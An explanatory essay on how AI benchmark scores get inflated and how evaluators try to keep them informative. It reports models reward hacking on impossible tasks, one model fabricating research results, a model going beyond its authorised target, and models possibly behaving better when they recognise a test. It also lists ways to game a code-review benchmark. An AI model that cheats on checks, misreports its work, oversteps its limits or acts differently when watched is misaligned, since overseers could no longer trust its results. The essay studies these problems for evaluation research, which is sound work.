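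Developers now report similar tests in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models. Some of these tests use tasks that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Impossible tasks | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | none | 45.0% | 37.5% |
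| Programming | do not hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer | do not hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row. But in these situations a model must either fail or cheat, so the rates probably overstate how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. The rates also do not show a steady decline across the industry, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often in METR's tests, came a few months later. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that it had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR adds that the wording of a task and the prompts in a harness can change the cheating rate, which makes rates from different laboratories hard to compare.

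After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

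*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that near-perfect scores were possible on most of eight leading agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. Cheating therefore does not always require an unusually capable model or a rare opportunity. This does not mean that any published score was obtained this way.

When a model cheats, a pass no longer implies that it did the task, so the theoretical reason for the metric fails. Even a very repeatable result can come from cheating, as on the task where o3 cheated 21 times out of 21.

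### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it takes to be tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 80% of test runs and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.8%, while the rate in use will be 9.1%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does less harm if it is equally common in testing and in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A model that finds a request for dangerous work suspicious in a test will probably find it suspicious in real use too, so the test can still be representative. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment is more misleading because that environment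 is absent in real use. Researchers therefore need records of real use for comparison.

Most of the evidence that models recognise tests comes from what they write in their reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra then mentioned tests much more often than Sol. Transformer notes that the true rate of recognition may be higher still, because Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, and reports that Apollo had doubts about the value of its own tests as a result.

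Different measures can disagree about the same model. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than recent Claude models did. Results from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic thought the Petri result was wrong.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators must now assume there is some chance that a model is trying to detect the test. The title refers to equipment that makes a car run cleaner during an emissions test than on the road. That assumption is a sensible precaution, but a model that mentions a test has not necessarily changed its behaviour because of it. To show a change, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour in similar situations where it does and does not recognise a test. If its behaviour does change, the test no longer predicts what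 the model will do outside it.

### How much reported progress is inflated?

Nobody can calculate from the cases above how much gaming has inflated benchmark scores overall. On GSM8K, contamination raised some models' scores by up to 8% and task practice gave newer models an average of 19 points, but these effects overlap, and the studies covered different models, all from 2024 or earlier. The Arena's scores use a different scale. Meta hasn't published its private scores, and most developers haven't published their training data.

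The amount of undetected cheating is also uncertain. METR compared two ways of finding reward hacking in the same set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One found three cases and the other found four, with two in common. If the two methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. But both methods would probably miss a well-hidden case, so the true total could be higher. An estimate based on five cases is also very rough.

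A drop in detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI had evidently not trained the model to hide it. METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving models equal practice removed most of the newer models' apparent advantage over older ones trained with the same computing power, but not the advantage of models trained with more computing power. A company therefore needs stronger evidence to claim that it has a more efficient way of training than to claim only that its larger model is better than its smaller one.

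## Can a metric stay informative once people compete on it?

Developers can raise a score by training on a benchmark's items, learning about its answer key from repeated scoring, practising for its format, or exploiting flaws in the scoring. Researchers have proposed remedies for each, but no remedy covers all four, and some conflict.

### Secret problems

The simplest way to stop models from memorising test items is to keep the items secret. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, only 12 of the current 338 problems are public. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model may run Python code while it works, and it must submit a short program that returns the answer so that a computer can grade it.

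OpenAI competes on the FrontierMath benchmark and has seen most of its problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems, and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the sponsorship and did not have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many contributing mathematicians did not know about the arrangement. In a statement in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch says it has a verbal agreement that OpenAI will not train on the problems.

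Epoch can partly test whether access helps, by comparing problems whose solutions OpenAI has with problems whose solutions it doesn't have. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, but the holdout sets are too small for that to be very reassuring. The 10-point gap on the lower tiers has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with both no advantage and an advantage of nearly 25 points.

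Keeping problems secret also doesn't stop a model from finding related work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

### What secrecy hid

Few people could check FrontierMath's problems, and many of the problems had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

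The update affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If each of those errors made a correct solution fail, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on that version therefore can't be compared directly with the 98% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, three months after the corrections.

On a set this small, 98% means Astra solved all but one problem. Unless OpenAI's access has changed since the GPT-5.4 test, Astra must have solved at least a dozen held-out problems, so seeing the solutions can't explain most of its score. Tier 4 is saturated anyway. Keeping the problems secret slows contamination, but it doesn't keep a test hard as models improve.

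*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for the opposite policy, that evaluators should publish each item, the test conditions, and every model's response with its score, wherever law and ethics allow. Its OpenEval archive, built as a demonstration, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

Models' scores on each item can point to a faulty item before anyone reads it. Suppose 20 models take a test. On a typical item, 9 of the 10 best models succeed and 4 of the 10 worst do. On another item, only 2 of the best succeed but 6 of the worst do. The answer key may be wrong for the second item, so that better models are marked wrong for correct answers. Someone has to read the item to confirm this, so publishing scores without the questions has limited value.

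Outsiders found the faults in GSM8K and SWE-bench because their items were public, but public items are also much easier to train on. A reasonable compromise is to publish item-level scores immediately and the items themselves once they no longer separate leading models. For FrontierMath, this would require OpenAI's cooperation, because under the terms Epoch described for the first 300 problems, Epoch can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

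### New items and unsolved ones

Replacing the items regularly also limits contamination. Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and software projects produce new bug reports every day. Hard original items take much more work to produce. Digital Applied (2026) describes each Tier 4 problem as the product of several weeks' research by a professor or postdoc.

Testing a model on new items can greatly change its score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws. Astra may have learned about the old flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. The two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

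The same uncertainty affects every comparison between versions of a benchmark. Suppose model A scores 70% on last year's items and 60% on this year's, and a new model B scores 72% on this year's. One way to put B on the old scale is to compare odds:

1. A's odds of success are 70/30 ≈ 2.33 on the old items and 60/40 = 1.5 on the new ones, so the old items multiply its odds by about 1.56.
2. B's odds on the new items are 72/28 ≈ 2.57.
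3. Multiplying these by 1.56 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80% on the old items.

This assumes that the change in difficulty affects both models equally and that A had not seen the old items. If contamination had raised A's old score from 65% to 70%, the correct figure for B would be about 76%. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running several old models on the new version, if they are still available.

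Epoch's newest mathematics test needs no secret answer key because nobody knew the answers when it was made. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, so testing one model can cost up to $20,400.

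By Epoch AI's count, people or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. Epoch lists the solutions publicly, with links to proofs and transcripts where they have been published. All of the solutions appeared after June, and as of 29 October, no model Epoch had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff later than that month. Future models may be trained on the solutions, so even this benchmark will gradually lose its protection against memorized answers. It also does little to distinguish between models that solve none of the problems.

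### Telling competitors less

Competitors can learn about a secret answer key from their scores alone, as the random-answer attack showed. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives away much less:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 percentage point.
2. A team submits its answers, and the organiser calculates the error rate.
3. If the error rate is more than one step below the team's best published rate, the organiser publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
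4. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again.

Suppose a team's published error rate is 20%. If its next submission has an error rate of 19.4% or 20.9%, the team still sees 20%. If the rate falls to 18.7%, the team sees 19%. An attacker who submits random answers can no longer tell which were slightly better than average. With steps of 1 percentage point, the leaderboard can show only about 100 improvements, however many times the team submits.

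On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that an attacker can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions to a test with n items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the square root of the number of submissions by 10, but this bound by only 1.26. However, halving the bound takes eight times as many items.

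A suitable step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that calculates it from the submissions' results. This version announces an improvement only if it is larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best, and n is the number of items. With 4,000 items and two submissions that disagree on 10% of them, the threshold is about half a percentage point. This is a loose significance test, at roughly the 15% level.

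They tested this version on a simulated attack with 4,000 leaderboard items. The ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Using the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the second test shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest teams but doesn't show that they needed it.

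A team with many accounts can still collect extra feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also can't protect a public benchmark, because developers can score their own models on it as often as they like. And it conflicts with publishing results for each item, since showing which answers were right would immediately reveal the key to a yes/no test.

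### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can prepare a model for a test's format even when the questions are kept secret. Training every model on the task before testing removes much of that advantage. In the experiment with 61 models, it also made the rankings from different benchmarks agree more.

A remedy like this should preserve rankings where benchmarks already agree, because otherwise the new rankings might only reflect the remedy itself. Wang and Heckel require this of their method, which needs only one solved example. They also report that it gave more stable results on a reasoning benchmark than ordinary training on solved examples.

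But the evaluator must be able to train every model, which outsiders can't do if a company gives them access only to the model's answers and not the model itself. Wang and Heckel also train models on the questions later used to score them, although without the answers. If a developer had to do this training on its own model, the questions would no longer be secret. The training also might not remove the advantage of a model that had memorised the answers.

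### Scoring what developers do

An evaluator can also choose evidence that is hard to fake. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses such evidence to evaluate tools that review proposed code changes. It counts a tool's suggestion as useful if a programmer acts on it. The benchmark draws on public GitHub activity every day and so far covers more than 500,000 proposed changes and 18 tools.

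A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, lists the review tool's suggestions and the issues the programmer fixed afterwards, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that programmers acted on, and recall is the share of fixed issues that the tool had pointed out. More than half of the changes show no human activity after the tool's review, so a suggestion may have gone unused only because nobody read it. The default filters, which keep 41% of the data, require at least one human comment or commit after the review, exclude changes proposed by bots, and allow at most 50 changes from one author using one tool in one repository.

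Human experts agreed with 85.6% of the model's matching decisions in a sample of 125. They judged that 60.7% of the comments in another sample of 150 identified real issues. Across 11 tools, the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with automated precision.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the results with an expert-labelled set of 50 changes. The precision rankings agreed at 0.69, with a wide interval from 0.12 to 0.94, but the F1 rankings did not agree (−0.05). The researchers had expected the F1 disagreement, because programmers fix selectively while experts try to list every fault. A buyer who wants few useless comments can put some trust in the precision ranking, but the expert labels don't support the ranking by F1, the benchmark's default score.

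The benchmark responds to real changes in the tools. It detected eight sudden shifts in their scores, five of which matched public release notes. In the five cases where the researchers had expert-labelled results from before and after the shift, the benchmark scores and the expert-labelled results moved in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues identify five ways to game the benchmark: using a tool mainly in repositories where most suggestions are accepted, writing suggestions that are easy for the judge model to match, flooding programmers with easy suggestions, creating repositories where a rival's suggestions are ignored, and improving a tool only while someone is measuring it. Continuous measurement defends well against the last, but two of the other defences are incomplete.

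They argue that flooding lowers precision because programmers ignore trivial suggestions, but programmers may accept them. Suppose a tool makes 10 suggestions on a large change and the programmer acts on 6 of them, out of 12 issues fixed in total. Precision is 60%, recall is 50% and F1 is 0.55. Now the tool adds 10 minor suggestions, such as clearer variable names, and the programmer accepts 9. Precision rises to 75% (15/20), recall to 71% (15/21) and F1 to 0.73. The judge has instructions to skip trivial formatting changes, which blocks only the crudest version of this strategy.

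Sabotage is also easier against a small tool than against a popular one. If a tool has 1,000 scored changes, a rival with 20 repositories could add another 1,000 under the limit of 50 per repository. The optional filter for repositories with several contributors would make this harder, but it is off by default. Zhang and colleagues expect to detect such clusters of repositories by monitoring. Acceptance could also become a weaker signal if programmers let AI agents apply every suggestion automatically.

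Most of the paper's authors work for Martian, the company that funded and maintains the benchmark. Two others work for Greptile and Augment, which sell review tools that the benchmark evaluates. Greptile came second on precision. The paper discloses these ties and publishes its code and a sample of the data, so outsiders can check part of the work.

### Outside evaluators and rules fixed in advance

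An outside evaluator can keep a developer from publishing only its best result. But the developer often controls the evaluator's access, funding or right to publish, as with FrontierMath and METR's reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Anthropic's research. Readers then get an independent judgement but may not be able to check much of the reasoning behind it.

Evaluators can make such judgements easier to trust by fixing the rules before they see any results. The rules should cover the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and how to treat runs in which a model cheats. That last choice alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold. The Erdős benchmark already fixes most of these conditions by giving every model the same problems, one attempt and the same budget.

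Rules made in advance can still turn out to be wrong, and Epoch was right not to keep faulty problems just because it had already chosen them. But corrections made after seeing models' answers can favour some models over others. For example, an AI-assisted review may be more likely to catch a wrong official answer when strong models disagree with it than when they make the same mistake. Evaluators can guard against this by applying the same checks to items that models pass and fail, and by rescoring old models on the corrected test alongside new ones.
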